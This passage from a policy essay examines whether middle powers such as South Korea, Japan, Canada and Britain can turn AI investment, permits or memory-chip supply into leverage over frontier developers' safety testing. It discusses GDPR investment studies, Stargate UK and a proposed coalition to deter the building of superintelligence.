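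Governments also spend their own money. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* describes Canada's £1.1 billion plan to expand computing capacity. South Korea plans to pass a special law this year to speed up permits and environmental reviews for AI and chip investment zones, according to RYT9's *South Korea to Pass a Special Law for AI and Chip Zones*. South Korea is strict about AI on paper, but investors probably care more that it is making AI factories and data centres easier to build.

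Talent helps explain Singapore's high investment per resident. Stanford HAI ranks Singapore and Switzerland among the world leaders in AI researchers and developers per capita. London already had Google DeepMind and several leading universities nearby before Britain decided how to regulate AI.

Market size pulls companies out of Canada. Stevenson and da Mota's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* cites a study of nearly 3,000 venture-backed start-ups founded by Canadians. Only a third of the high-potential ones launched in 2024 kept their headquarters in Canada, although no AI law was in force there. The paper attributes this to the cost of complying with several countries' rules. That may be part of the reason, but American customers and investors would attract founders even if every country had the same rules.

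Amazon's cloud business similarly complains, according to Shim, that rules which differ from country to country discourage AI investment. If so, a small country that copies a larger market's strict rules might put off fewer investors than one that writes milder rules of its own.

### What did Europe's privacy law do to investment?

The five countries' figures can't show cause and effect, because too much else changed. The best causal evidence about strict law and technology investment is older and concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding for technology companies in the EU with funding for similar American companies, before and after that date. If funding for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any new gap is the effect of the law.

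A 2018 working paper found that after the GDPR took effect, the number of EU investment deals per week fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent. A later study of apps in Google's store, by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found that about a third of the apps left after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half.

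These studies are good evidence that strict technology law can reduce investment, but they measure short-run effects. Their comparison with the United States would also overstate Europe's loss if investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, because the law would then have raised American investment as well as lowering European investment.

The GDPR also covered almost every company that handled personal data, including start-ups with three employees. Rules limited to frontier models would cover perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. They wouldn't add paperwork for Korean or British start-ups, though those start-ups would suffer if a developer responded by withholding its model from their country. A middle power would therefore probably lose much less domestic investment by regulating only frontier developers than by regulating every AI product.

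### Have investors accepted safety conditions from their hosts?

The evidence that investment brings influence is even weaker. No frontier developer is known to have accepted a binding safety condition in return for a site, a permit or a power connection in any of the five countries.

The best evidence that local presence helps a country gain influence is that Anthropic signed memoranda with Japan, South Korea and Singapore around the time it opened offices there. An office opening brings executives and ministers together, and both want something to announce. But the memoranda contain few commitments, and Australia got similar terms.

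Stargate UK offers a rough test of whether access to AI models depends on investment. OpenAI paused the data centre project in April 2026, but AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that September. If OpenAI had been giving access as part of a deal that included the data centre, or in return for favours from the British government, the pause should have strained the arrangement. Access seems to have depended on AISI's skill and, that month, on the White House.

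Investment also seems to have brought little influence over AI safety in other cases. Meta is putting C$13 billion into its data centre in Alberta but has not signed the Paris declaration on AI safety, which Canada signed. OpenAI opened its Seoul office nine months before Anthropic, but Anthropic was the first to register the local representative required by Korean law. OpenAI has promised Singapore more than S$300 million but is not known to have given Singapore's testers access to unreleased models.

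In theory, a host government should gain bargaining power once a company has built something in its country. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, writing about mines and oil fields. The government first offers good terms because the company could build elsewhere. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can ask for more.

Data centres fit this pattern only partly. The building and its power connection stay where they are, but the owner can move the chips or send the work to another country. Imposing safety conditions on a finished data centre would also discourage future investors. A better time to impose them is probably when a company applies for scarce electricity, since many data centres are competing for it. Even then, the conditions would apply to the data centre's operator, which in Loughton was Nscale, not the company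 that trained the model.

### Have governments softened their rules to keep investors?

Some governments have changed their policies under pressure, though Washington usually pushed harder than any single investor. Canada scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December, the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain in a dispute over issues including Britain's digital tax and food rules. Technology companies' investment plans were part of the same diplomatic package, which gave Washington leverage.

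Britain's delay to its AI bill is the most relevant case for safety, since the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. Investment may have been part of the motive, but there is no public evidence that any developer made a project conditional on dropping the bill. Even with the bill delayed, Stargate UK lost its start date and Loughton lost its main tenant.

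Months after OpenAI complained about copyright, the British government had made no clear concession. In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still citing copyright law as a barrier to building frontier models in Britain. A government can evidently resist an investor when domestic industries, in this case publishing and music, push back. Campaigners and some MPs support frontier safety, but no comparable industry does.

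South Korea has postponed fines and is easing planning rules, but it hasn't repealed the safety duty. It had little reason to repeal it, because the duty covers no known model. Pressure to soften the law would be greater if it started to cost a large investor money.

Foreign investment can also move control of a company abroad. In its paper on middle powers, Chatham House calls the 2014 sale of DeepMind to Google, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain, though at the time the deal seemed to show confidence in British AI. Chatham House recommends that countries review foreign purchases of important AI companies and have the power to block them, which is nearly the opposite of seeking investment on any terms.

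### What do frontier developers need from South Korea and Japan?

Frontier developers depend on some middle powers for hardware far more than they depend on those countries' AI rules. The processors that train AI models need stacks of very fast memory beside them. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron is the third large producer. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected to need up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month from the two Korean companies for its data centres. The announcement covered supply and new data centres but not safety testing.

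Besides silicon wafers, Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print the smallest circuits. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply those chemicals for the most advanced printing process. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the printing machines for that process, and Chatham House describes this position as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands.

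So far this dependence has given companies access more than it has given governments influence. Samsung and SK Hynix were among the first Korean organisations to get Mythos, which they use to defend their systems. Their importance to the AI industry may have helped them get it, but they are also obvious targets for hackers.

Chatham House suggests a formal exchange in which a country offers developers its specialised capability for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. A government could ask for pre-release testing in the same deal. But in South Korea, SK Hynix signs the supply contracts, and it has no commercial reason to use its bargaining power to help a safety institute. The government would have to use export licences, which would turn a business deal into a trade dispute.

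A smaller country can get concessions with other resources. Leicht credits the United Arab Emirates with using its money and energy supplies to get Washington to change its chip export rules, and calls this the only serious feat of its kind by a middle power. But the Emirates asked for chips, which American companies were eager to sell. A request to restrict what those companies build would meet much more resistance.

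### Should they use it to stop dangerous AI?

The most ambitious proposal comes from Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In a 2025 paper, their researchers argue that a coalition of middle powers could deter even the United States and China from building it. Members would ban dangerous AI research at home and check one another's compliance. They would then restrict trade with countries that refused to join, starting with goods needed to develop AI, and could widen the restrictions as the coalition grew. Members would also protect one another against retaliation.

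Using chip supplies as leverage is attractive because a developer can ignore a test report but can't train its next model without memory chips. It would also give South Korea and Japan far more influence over developers than the fines or government contracts they now have.

The United States has ways to respond, however. Korean chipmakers use American equipment and software, so American export rules can reach their products. In December 2024 Washington used such rules to limit sales of advanced memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. South Korea and Japan also rely on American troops for their defence. An embargo would also not affect the processors already installed, which could keep training models for years.

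Japan has tried something similar on a small scale. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, it tightened export controls on three chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, that Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japan. The Korean companies found other suppliers, built up stocks and developed substitutes, and their production never stopped. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Advanced memory would be harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, but American buyers would have the same reason to look for other suppliers, and Micron would want their business.

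Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move" that might appeal to governments that had missed out on the AI economy but would harm their strategic interests. He also worries that such moves would make world politics more volatile. The proposal's supporters can answer that these losses are small compared with losing control of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely that disaster is, and whether a trade war between allies would make it less likely or push Washington to build faster and share less.

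A narrower demand would be easier to defend. South Korea could ask for early testing in Korean while making clear that memory shipments would continue whatever the answer. That would use its importance as a supplier to get a hearing without threatening anyone. AISI got further than this without any memory chips to supply.
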